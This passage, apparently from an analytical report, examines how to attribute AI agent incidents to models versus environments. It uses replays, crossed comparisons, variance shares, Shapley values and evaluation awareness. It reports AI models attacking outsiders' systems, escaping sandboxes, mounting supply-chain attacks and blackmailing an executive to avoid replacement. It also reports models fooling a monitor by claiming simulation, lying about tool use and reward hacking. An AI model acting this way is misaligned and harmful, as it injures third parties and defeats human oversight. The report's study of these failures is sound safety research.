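Researchers can also simulate the incident and have a model do the whole task from the start. Anthropic built a misconfigured cybersecurity test that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits, and reported results from 150 runs. It counted an act as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. Anthropic also built coding tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

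| Model | Severely harmful act in the reconstructed test | Attempt to leave the sandbox in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |

Mythos 5 did clearly worse than the other models in the reconstructed test. The two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5, but no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which were also involved in real incidents. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to try to escape in the sandbox tasks, although its chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6.

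The 82% figure isn't an estimate of how often Mythos 5 causes harm in real tests. Another model, acting as an auditor, set up each situation and tried to draw out misbehaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment. Anthropic also doesn't know how often real work presents an impossible task with unclear limits.

A more fundamental problem is that the models were right to suspect a simulation. In every run with a severely harmful act, the model's reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs, and in the other 24% it treated the systems as real but the people as bots or actors. The reconstruction therefore measures how models behave when they correctly assume that nobody can be hurt, but the real incident was dangerous because that assumption was false.

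Newer models may make this problem worse. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. In more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of cases, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. The low rate for Mythos 5.2 could reflect better judgement, better recognition of tests, or both.

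In another Anthropic evaluation, Siren, which used routine tasks, Mythos 5 misused outside resources in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026). Mythos 5's rate was roughly two to two and a half times Mythos 5.1's in the reconstruction and in both later tests. This consistency makes it less likely that the difference came from one oddly designed test, although Anthropic ran all three. Stating the environment's rules in Siren also reduced attempts to get around them, which supports the idea that clearer limits in the original prompts would have helped.

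### Looking for the cause in training

Replays can show that a model contributed to an incident without showing how it came to behave that way. Anthropic's August post describes a test of one possible cause, reward hacking, in which a model in training earns its reward without doing the task as intended. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed reward hacking.

It then ran that model, a variant of Opus 4.8, in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. The variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs (interval roughly 26% to 52%), while ordinary Opus 4.8 and seven other production models never did. The variant and ordinary Opus 4.8 faced the same situation and differed mainly in the extra training, so this is strong evidence that bad training environments can cause such behaviour. It is weaker evidence about the real incidents, because Mythos 5 was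 one of the seven other production models.

Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training records for biased reasoning and found mild forms in 3.4% of episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. The rate didn't rise, so training probably wasn't consistently rewarding such reasoning. But many training tasks are simulations, and Anthropic suggests that models may have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are uncertain.

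Anthropic also developed training tasks that were impossible to complete, where the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. It dropped them from the final training of Mythos 5, partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy, but later found that they were useful. It compared versions of the model trained from the same midway point, where the average score for biased reasoning was about 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The score fell to 2.8 in the version trained with more of these tasks and to 4.1 in the released Mythos 5.

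Anthropic now calls the omission a mistake, and the comparison supports that view. But the final training of Mythos 5 also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, which could plausibly discourage a model from asking whether something is allowed. The missing tasks may not explain the whole difference, and Anthropic says it has found no single root cause.

### Sorting the causes of one incident

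In Ezell and colleagues' account, system factors, such as training and the scaffold, and contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the available information, lead to cognitive errors, which in turn lead to incidents. These errors are failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action execution. They use "cognitive" to describe faults visible in an agent's behaviour, without claiming that the agent has a human-like mind.

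Their framework produces hypotheses, and replays can test some of them. The table applies it to the research model's incident.

| Factor | In this incident | Evidence from replays |
|---|---|---|
| Context: task | The target shut down, and the model had no way to abandon the task | With an exit and no penalty, it gave up every time near the shutdown |
| Context: information | The prompt denied internet access | No replay corrected only this statement |
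| Context: tools | The internet connection was open | None, but a closed connection would have kept the model away from outsiders |
| Error of understanding | The model took the real internet for a replica | It reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays |
| Error of decision-making | It attacked systems near its target without establishing who owned them | It almost always went ahead when replayed from that moment |
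| System: training | The model kept pursuing the task | Mythos 5.1 stood down in about 75% of replays from that moment |

There is little sign of an error in observation or action execution, because the model ran tests, recorded the results, and carried out its plan competently. Better observation or technical skill would not have helped.

An exit, a closed connection or a different model would each probably have prevented this incident. Replays at a few chosen moments can't show whether an investigator can also assign each a share of the cause.

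### Who can check the results?

Anthropic built the models, chose which moments to replay, wrote the edits and designed the graders, which were also language models. It has a commercial interest in presenting its newer models as safer. Its September findings were less flattering than July's, which counts in its favour, but the comparisons in which its newer models do better deserve more outside scrutiny than the unflattering findings.

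Grader errors are a particular concern because they may depend on what the model writes. If a grader instead missed 20% of harmful acts in every condition, Opus 4.7's rates of 69% and 23% would appear as about 55% and 18%, and the conclusion would be the same. The Anthropic monitor that missed the Mythos 5 incident flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning about a simulation led the monitor to classify them as harmless. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. A grader with the same weakness could make a model that rationalises look safer than one that doesn't. Anthropic staff read the outputs that the graders flagged, which would catch false alarms more easily than missed cases.

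AISI's study of its own incident is a partial outside check. The attack rate there also did not fall when AISI made clear that the target was real. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza* reports that during its attacks the model often wrongly concluded that its targets were simulated, and almost never considered the harm it might do. AISI had deliberately provided internet access, so a false statement that there was none can't fully explain this behaviour.

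METR has agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents. It has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement was for eight weeks and could be extended. METR's findings do not appear to be public yet. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November report on Anthropic was about the use of AI to speed up research and is separate from the investigation.

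*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a lighter METR review based only on an internal Anthropic document. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Reviewers working only from a document can find weaknesses in its argument, but they can't rerun the experiments behind it.

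Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 record, so other researchers can read it and propose edits that Anthropic didn't try. To test those edits, they would need access to the same version of Mythos 5. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers arrange secure model access for investigators of severe incidents and keep the complete inputs, the model's settings and the state of its tools, so that someone else can repeat the replay.

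## What is learned by running several systems in several environments?

Replays compare models at a few moments chosen after something went wrong. In a crossed comparison, a tester runs every system in every environment from the start and counts the incidents in each combination. This can show whether a difference between models carries over to other tasks and settings. Anthropic's nine-model replay had a similar layout, with three recorded moments in place of environments.

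The usual model of a crossed comparison splits each result into five parts:

outcome = average + system effect + environment effect + interaction + noise

Suppose agents A and B each run in a closed and an open environment, with these true incident rates.

| | Closed environment | Open environment | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| Agent B | 4% | 16% | 10% |
| Mean | 3% | 11% | 7% |

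The average rate is 7%. An agent's system effect is its mean rate minus that average, which is −3 points for A and +3 for B. The environment effect is −4 points for the closed environment and +4 for the open one. From these we would predict a rate of 7 + 3 + 4 = 14% for B in the open environment. Its true rate is 16%, and the remaining two points are the interaction, because the open environment raises B's rate more than A's. Noise is the difference between a true rate and the rate observed in a particular set of runs.

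We compute variance shares by squaring each effect and averaging over the four combinations. This gives 9 for the system, 16 for the environment and 4 for the interaction, a total of 29. The system therefore accounts for 31% of the variance, the environment for 55% and the interaction for 14%.

These shares divide the variance among the four underlying rates. Single runs vary much more because each one either has an incident or doesn't, which is mostly chance. In this example, 96% of the variance among single runs is noise and only about 1% comes from the system. The figures "31%" and "1%" describe the same two agents, so a reader needs to know which variance the analyst divided.

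### Why each combination needs repeated runs

If a tester runs each system once in each environment, whatever is left after subtracting the average and the main effects of system and environment could be interaction or noise. Repeated runs separate the two, because runs of the same system in the same environment can differ only through noise.

An agent's results can vary a lot even when it repeats the same task. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton ran each task five times. They scored an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is its success rate on that task. The score is 1 if every attempt ends the same way and 0 if half succeed. *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*, a page on the Princeton group's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), lists an average score of 0.44 for that OpenAI model on a set of customer-service tasks. An agent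 that got the same result in five of every six attempts at each task would also score about 0.44.

Interactions take many runs to measure. In the example, the interaction is

(B open − B closed − A open + A closed) ÷ 4 = (16 − 4 − 6 + 2) ÷ 4 = 2 points

and the noise in all four rates feeds into it. With 100 runs of each combination, the 95% interval is about −0.4 to 4.4 points, so the tester couldn't rule out an interaction of zero. With 1,000 runs of each, it narrows to about 1.2 to 2.8.

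Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale. If B's rate in the open environment were 12%, opening the environment would triple both agents' rates, so there would be no interaction on a ratio scale. There would still be one on a difference scale, because B's rate would rise by eight percentage points and A's by four.

### AISI's seven models

AISI's July test had a crossed layout, with seven models run on both an existing simulated network and a new one to compare the two networks. AISI gives the number of runs for two of the models. Of the ten affected runs, nine were Mythos 5's and one was GPT-5.6 Sol's.

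| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

If the ten affected runs were divided at random between the two named models, a split at least as lopsided as 9 to 1 would occur about 2% of the time (Fisher's exact test, *p* ≈ 0.02). Comparing Mythos 5 with all six other models gives *p* ≈ 0.0003. But Mythos 5 was singled out because of its result, and any of the seven models might have stood out, so a fairer figure is seven times that, or about 0.002.

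The models also faced much the same conditions. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks that agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but it didn't specify how agents could use the open internet. That gap probably contributed to the incident, but it can't by itself explain why Mythos 5 overstepped more often than the other models, because their prompts had the same gap.

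The *p*-values assume independent runs, but later agents reused material that an earlier one had left in public. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. If two of the nine Mythos 5 runs would have stayed within limits without the leftover material, the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol becomes 7 in 43 against 1 in 35, and *p* rises to 0.07. If five would have, *p* rises to 0.37. The order of the runs also matters, because a model tested later has more leftover material to find. A tester can randomise the order and reset its own machines between runs, but some of this material was on GitHub, outside AISI's control.

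Faulty prompts could also have created part of the gap. AISI's published summary says that the fault affected "a number of runs" but doesn't break them down by model. Suppose both models overstepped in 30% of runs with a faulty prompt and in no others. If 30 of Mythos 5's runs had the fault and only 3 of GPT-5.6 Sol's did, we would expect Mythos 5 to overstep in 9 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 0.9, almost exactly what AISI found, even though the models were equally risky. This can't be the full explanation, because AISI also saw agents overstep when their instructions were sound, and Mythos 5 did worse than other models in replays. A count of faulty prompts for each model would show how much of the gap remains after accounting for them.

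AISI's summary doesn't split the affected runs by network either, so it gives no estimate of the environment effect or the interaction. Even a full breakdown would be imprecise, because seven models and two networks make 14 combinations, with fewer than nine runs each on average. Nine runs without an incident are compatible with a true rate of up to about 28%.

### Two tests that rank the same models in opposite orders

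In a further comparison that AISI published in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that other people rely on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports rates of 29.2% of runs for a pre-release version of Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those percentages would fit 14 and 3 runs out of 48. If those were the counts and the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 23-point gap is about 8 to 37 points.

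The two models rank the other way in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions, get around controls or take similar actions in realistic browsing and office settings. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a security company's blog post, quotes OpenAI's figures for going beyond an authorised target, which are 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for Astra.

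| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: unsanctioned supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |

If we treat these results as a crossed comparison, the system accounts for 11% of the variance, the test for 3% and the interaction for 86%. Most of that interaction may come from the definitions, since AISI and OpenAI counted different acts. It could also reflect a real difference in disposition: Astra may stay closer to a stated target but be more willing to attack third parties when looking for a way to proceed. To distinguish these explanations, a tester would have to count both acts in both simulations. Until then, neither result justifies calling either model safer in general, and an operator should give more weight to the test that is closer to its own work.

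AISI's earlier tests of cheating found smaller differences between models. AISI defined cheating as pursuing the goal of a cybersecurity task by unintended or forbidden means, and every model it tested for this attempted it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs, more than either Anthropic model, although it overstepped much less than Mythos 5 did in July. This is only a hint that the ranking depends on the environment, because Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 are different models.

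### Separating the model from the scaffold

A system consists of a model and a scaffold, and testers can also run each model with each scaffold. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) combined seven models with three scaffolds and compared the 21 pairs on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work done through typed commands. MiniSWE is a lightweight scaffold, OpenHands has a wide range of tools, and Terminus2 is built around the command line. The table gives the percentage of tasks each pair completed.

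| | GPT-5 | Claude | Devstral | DeepSeek | Kimi | Qwen | Gemini | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniSWE | 34 | 35 | 36 | 27 | 33 | 29 | 19 | 30.4 |
| OpenHands | 45 | 35 | 31 | 35 | 31 | 31 | 30 | 34.0 |
| Terminus2 | 39 | 40 | 41 | 43 | 33 | 29 | 40 | 37.9 |
| Mean | 39.3 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 35.0 | 32.3 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 34.1 |

Gemini completed twice as many tasks with Terminus2 as with MiniSWE, while Qwen's results barely changed. DeepSeek ranked sixth of the seven models with MiniSWE and first with Terminus2. These are success rates, but the same arithmetic applies to incident rates.

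Applying the variance formula to the table gives shares of 33.5% for the model, 26.7% for the scaffold, and 39.8% for interaction and noise together. The model's larger share doesn't show that it matters more than the scaffold, because there are seven models and only three scaffolds, and chance alone produces more variance among seven means than among three. If the pairs differed only by noise, we would still expect shares of 30% for the model, 10% for the scaffold, and 60% for the rest.

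The model's share is therefore barely larger than noise would produce, while the scaffold's is well above that level. A standard F-test, which treats all remaining variation as noise, gives a *p* of about 0.2 for models and 0.05 for scaffolds. Once the expected noise is subtracted, the estimated variance among scaffolds is about twice that among models. However, three scaffolds are a very small sample, and the model's share would have been larger if the test had included much weaker models.

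Each pair tried each task only once, so nobody can tell how much of the 39.8% is interaction, and DeepSeek's jump from sixth to first may be partly luck. Zhao and colleagues also kept only 89 of their 240 tasks, the ones with comparable records, after 1,197 of a possible 5,040 runs ended abnormally or failed to finish. They attribute those failures mainly to infrastructure, but if one scaffold crashed more often on hard tasks, leaving those tasks out would hide part of its effect.

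The shares of variance also depend on the outcome measured. Zhao and colleagues classified the decisive error in each failed run, and called it epistemic if the agent had misused information already available to it. Epistemic errors caused between 44% and 80% of failures, depending on the pair of model and scaffold. The model accounts for 42% of the variance in those percentages and the scaffold for 17%.

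Zhao and colleagues attributed only 9.4% of decisive errors to the environment, mostly to obstacles outside the agent's control. This figure understates the environment's contribution because they gave each error only one label. In one run, the agent tried to use a program that grants administrator rights, found that it wasn't installed, and wrongly concluded that it lacked permission to do the task. They correctly labeled this a false assumption by the agent, but the error would not have happened on a computer that had the program.

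### The same agents on faulty tasks

The customer-service tasks in the Princeton study show how agents' violation rates differ between a faulty environment and a sound one. They come from τ-bench, a benchmark in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for an airline's simulated customers. According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page, 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore relied on the other 26. A language model checked each run for violations, including changes the customer hadn't approved, incorrect charges and skipped identity checks.

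Princeton HAL's leaderboard has results for 13 agents on each set of tasks, in *Safety on τ-bench (airline, original)* and *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The figures below are based on the assumption that the 13 agents are the same in both.

| | All 50 tasks | The 26 sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 44% | 62% |
| Mean violation rate | 19% | 14% |
| Lowest and highest violation rates | 5% and 41% | 1% and 33% |

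Because the full set includes the sound tasks, we can work out the violation rate on the faulty ones:

(50 × 19.4% − 26 × 14.3%) ÷ 24 ≈ 25%

The agents broke the rules in about 25% of runs on faulty tasks and 14% on sound ones. A violation rate calculated from all 50 tasks would have overstated these agents' rate on sound tasks by about a third.

If a faulty task has a wrong answer key, a correct run can count as a failure, but the agent's behavior is unaffected because agents never see the key. This helps explain why the success rate rose by 18 points while the violation rate fell by only five. Contradictory policies can add violations, either by leaving an agent with no permitted action or by leading the judge to record a violation whatever the agent does.

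Rabanser and colleagues dropped the 24 faulty tasks instead of repairing them, which also weakens the comparison. The 26 that remain may be easier or less tempting, in which case violations fell partly because the set of tasks changed. Repairing the 24 tasks and running the same agents again would settle this.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports a similar distortion in success rates. The share of airline tasks that models completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0% on a corrected subset. The paper's search for suspect tasks began with those that almost no agent completed and those on which the more capable agents failed relatively often. Finding either pattern requires testing several systems. When every system fails on the same task, it is reasonable to suspect the environment.

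### Operators that use several systems

Outside the laboratory, no experimenter assigns agents to operators. If operator X uses only agent A and has incidents in 2% of its runs, while operator Y uses only agent B and has them in 6%, the gap of four percentage points could come from the agents, the operators or both. A third operator, Z, that uses both agents makes it possible to separate the agents' effect from the operators'.

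| Operator | Rate with agent A | Rate with agent B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2% | Not used |
| Y | Not used | 6% |
| Z | 3% | 4% |

At Z, B's rate is one percentage point higher than A's. If B adds one point everywhere, Y's rate with A would be 5%. In that case, one point of the gap between X and Y would come from the agents and three would come from the operators.

Economists use this approach to study pay. A well-paid worker at a well-paying company may be skilled, or may just have a generous employer. Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis (1999), in *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms*, modelled the logarithm of pay as the sum of a worker effect, a firm effect, the effects of measured characteristics such as experience, and noise. They had records of more than a million French workers at more than 500,000 firms, and used people who changed jobs to compare firms. Worker effects explained more of the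 variation in pay than firm effects did.

The method can only compare firms that are linked by a chain of job moves, and it could likewise only compare agents that are linked by a chain of shared operators. If hospitals used only agents A and B, banks used only C and D, and no operator used agents from both pairs, the data would not show whether A is safer than C. When there are few links, noise in them also makes the estimated differences between operators larger than the real ones. It would take about 5,300 runs with each agent to distinguish Z's incident rates of 3% and 4% with reasonable confidence.

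The calculation also assumes that system and environment do not interact. If B is worse only where agents have open internet access, and Z restricts access, the one-point difference at Z is weak evidence about Y. Comparing operators that switch in opposite directions partly checks this assumption. If the effects simply add, moving from A to B should raise the rate by as much as moving from B to A lowers it.

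The reason for a switch matters too. An operator that replaces its agent after a run of bad luck will probably see fewer incidents whichever agent it picks, because of regression to the mean. If a developer moves all its customers to a new model on the same day, the effects of anything else that changed that day will look like effects of the model, so staggered upgrades are more informative. Unlike employers, operators can also keep two agents and assign each job to one of them at random.

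Public incident reports can't support this kind of analysis yet. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, examined 695 incidents from two public databases and argue that the same model on the same task can fail differently depending on how much it does between points of human involvement. They wanted to compare deployments in finer detail, including approval requirements and the range of actions an agent could take, but reports rarely recorded these consistently enough. Their collection also has no figures for exposure.

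### When a contribution depends on the order of the changes

Even perfect data may not determine how much of a rate belongs to the system. Suppose we know the following rates exactly.

| | Sealed environment | Open environment |
|---|---|---|
| Careful system | 0% | 1% |
| Reckless system | 0% | 20% |

When an operator moves from the careful system in a sealed environment to the reckless system in an open one, its incident rate rises from 0% to 20%. If the system changes first, the rate stays at 0% until the environment is opened, which adds all 20 percentage points. If the environment changes first, that change adds 1 point and the change of system adds 19. The system's contribution is therefore 0 or 19 points depending on the order, and the table provides no basis for choosing one order over the other.

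In his 1974 paper *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin compared two ways of building a wall. If two people both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each person's bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't measure how much of the wall each person built, because the wall needs both. Similarly, when an incident requires both a reckless system and an open connection, we can't measure how much of it each one caused.

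Variance shares have the same difficulty. Lewontin criticised attempts to say how much of a human trait is due to genes and how much to environment. He argued that such shares depend on the mix of genes and environments in the population studied, so they change when the mix changes, even if every gene works as before. We can test this on the table above by assigning half of all runs to each system and varying the proportion of runs in the open environment.

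| Runs in the open environment | System's share of variance | Environment's share | Interaction's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 52% | 43% |
| 50% | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| 90% | 80% | 11% | 9% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The four incident rates are the same in every row. An analyst who sampled mostly sealed environments would report that the system hardly matters, while one who sampled mostly open environments would report that it accounts for nearly all of the variation in incident rates.

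The airline results show the same pattern. Among all 13 agents, the choice between the full and the sound set of tasks accounts for about 5% of the variance in violation rates. Most of the rest comes from differences between agents, which include old and weak ones such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, which committed violations in 33% of its runs on the sound tasks. Among the three agents with the lowest rates, the choice of tasks accounts for nearly 90% of the variance, assuming that the same three have the lowest rates on both sets. Including a few agents with high violation rates in a study is therefore enough to make the environment look unimportant.

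Lewontin recommended studying the norm of reaction, which records how each genotype develops across a range of environments. For agents, the equivalent is the table of incident rates, with one row per system and one column per environment. A buyer can look up the column that matches its own conditions, which it can't do with a variance share.

Variance shares still correctly show whether incident rates within a fixed fleet differ mainly between systems or mainly between departments. They also carry over better to other fleets when interactions are small, because the size of each effect is then nearly the same everywhere. But an operator would have to measure the interactions before relying on this.

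### Shapley values as a convention

People might still need a single division, for example if a developer and an operator agree to split the cost of incidents in proportion to what each contributed. Lloyd Shapley's *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953) gives a rule that averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of the changes. In the example, the system's share is (0 + 19) ÷ 2 = 9.5 points and the environment's is (20 + 1) ÷ 2 = 10.5.

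The case for using Shapley values is that no other rule has all four of these attractive properties. The contributions add up to the total change. Two factors that always have the same effect receive the same amount. A factor that never makes a difference receives nothing. If there are two kinds of loss, dividing them separately and adding the results gives the same answer as dividing them together. A contract based on Shapley values would also give the parties no reason to argue about which change came first.

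Those properties make the division consistent, but it still depends on how the analyst lists the factors. Suppose incidents occur only when the system is reckless, the connection is open and the task is impossible, and then in 20% of runs. If the analyst counts the connection and the task as one environmental factor, the system's share is half of the total, or 10 percentage points. If the analyst counts them separately, each of the three factors gets a third, and the system's share falls to 6.7 points. A developer would prefer the longer list of environmental factors, so the parties to a contract should agree on the list before any incident happens.

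The attribution also depends on the starting point. If the operator's connection had always been open, switching from the careful system to the reckless one would raise the rate from 1% to 20%, and all 19 percentage points would be attributed to the system.

Shapley values are also a poor guide to what to fix. Going back to the careful system would cut the incident rate from 20% to 1%, and sealing the environment would cut it to zero. But because the system is assigned only 9.5 points, a reader might conclude that replacing it would only halve the rate.

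## Do rates measured in tests hold in ordinary use?

A table of incident rates by system and environment usually comes from tests, but operators want to know what will happen in their ordinary work. To carry the rates over, we can use direct standardisation again, with the operator's own work as the standard mix:

expected rate in use = sum, over all kinds of situation, of rate measured in tests × share of use

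The next table applies this to a hypothetical agent. Its incidents are minor in the first two situations, but in the third it breaks into outsiders' systems.

| Situation | Share of use | Rate in tests | Expected incidents per million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task has a permitted solution | 98.99% | 0.001% | 10 |
| Task looks impossible, no internet access | 1% | 0.2% | 20 |
| Task looks impossible, open internet access | 0.01% | 30% | 30 |
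| All use | 100% | | 60 |

If a tester ran each situation equally often, the average incident rate would be about 10%, roughly 1,700 times the 0.006% expected in use. Every severe incident occurs in the rare situation, so the forecast of break-ins depends heavily on that situation's share of use. If the share were 0.05% instead of 0.01%, the operator should expect 150 break-ins per million runs instead of 30.

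The calculation works only if the list includes every situation that matters, the tester has measured the rate in each one, and the system behaves the same way in a test as in the same situation in use. The last condition is the most specific to AI, because a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour.

### Evaluation awareness

Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that it has already influenced the results of alignment tests. If *a* is the share of runs in which a model takes itself to be in a test, then

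incident rate = *a* × rate when aware + (1 − *a*) × rate when unaware

Awareness therefore distorts a forecast only if the model acts differently when aware and *a* differs between test and use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) similarly argues that a high-stakes task may look like a test wherever the model encounters it, so if the tasks are the same in use, the model will be just as suspicious there and the test will still be representative.

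The best-known measurement comes from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (June 2025). Models played an email agent at a fictional company and learned that an executive was about to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 86% of samples when it faced only the threat of replacement, and in 96% when the company's plans also conflicted with its assigned goal. Anthropic then collected 500 samples in which it also told the model that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment and should consider which before proceeding.

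| What Opus 4 stated | Approximate number of samples | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| The situation was real | 107 | 55.1% |
| It was in an evaluation | 324 | 6.5% |
| Neither | 69 | Not given |

The gap is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that believing the situation was real caused the blackmail. Anthropic didn't randomly assign that belief to samples, so whatever led the model to call the situation real may also have led it to blackmail.

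Suppose Opus 4 reasoned hastily in 20% of samples and carefully in the rest. When hasty, it called the situation real 80% of the time and resorted to blackmail 65% of the time. When careful, it called the situation real 5% of the time and resorted to blackmail 3% of the time. Suppose also that, within each group, the blackmail rate was the same whether or not the model called the situation real. The overall blackmail rate would then be about 53% when the model called the situation real and 6% when it didn't. That is nearly the same gap as Anthropic found, even though the stated belief had no effect.

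The same experiment allows a better comparison, between samples with and without the notice, because Anthropic controlled whether it was there. Even if every sample in the "neither" group ended in blackmail, the overall rate with the notice would be at most 30%, well below the 86% or 96% without it. The notice clearly reduced blackmail, but it asked the model to stop and deliberate as well as to consider whether it was in a test, and deliberating might have helped by itself.

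### Changing awareness on purpose

More recent experiments manipulate awareness directly. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' own values bias their answers, began every prompt with a sentence saying that the prompt was part of a test of the model's behaviour. In almost all models, the sentence made statements of awareness more common and greatly reduced the bias. This is good evidence that awareness reduces the bias, although the sentence could also have acted as a hint to be careful.

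Labeling a test scenario "deployment" may do little to stop a model from treating it as a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that produces a marker when it detects a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation cut the marker's frequency to nearly zero, but telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect. The paper's explanation is that a deployed model can still be under evaluation.

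Researchers can also suppress a model's awareness of being tested by weakening the patterns of internal activity associated with tests. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that this sometimes increased misaligned responses in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that when Anthropic tried it on Mythos Preview, the model cooperated more with human misuse, but deception and power-seeking changed little. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher describes removing the evaluation-aware passages from a model's reasoning, after which covert behaviour increased. The size of the effect evidently depends on the behaviour, so a tester can't correct every measured rate by the same factor.

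Making tests more realistic has had mixed results. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) found increases in some misaligned behaviours for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and examined cases where misbehaviour decreased for GPT-5.5. But the added realism affected more than whether models could tell they were being tested. In the original scenarios, the simulated user typically announced a harmful purpose and the model refused, while the realistic ones presented the harmful request as routine professional work. A model could therefore fail the realistic version because it didn't notice the harm, even if it recognised neither version as a test.

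A model's statements about being tested are also an imperfect measure of its awareness. *Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k rollouts*, an independent experiment on six models, found that prompt framing predicted changes in refusals better than statements of awareness in the models' reasoning did. A tester who discards every run that mentions a test may still keep many in which the model behaved as though it were being tested.

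### Predicting rates from real conversations

OpenAI avoids much of this problem by building tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next response. Automated graders checked these responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same graders checked the new model's real conversations, so the researchers could compare predicted rates with observed ones. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

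The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | Predicted | Observed | Previous model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 281.2 | 259.1 | 256.0 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Assisting violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

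OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the simulation's predictions had a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. The simulation predicted that lying about tools would more than triple. Its largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The observed rate was 21 times the predicted rate.

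Predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but almost any sensible forecast would correlate well with the outcome, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the correlation was about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumed the previous model's rates would continue.

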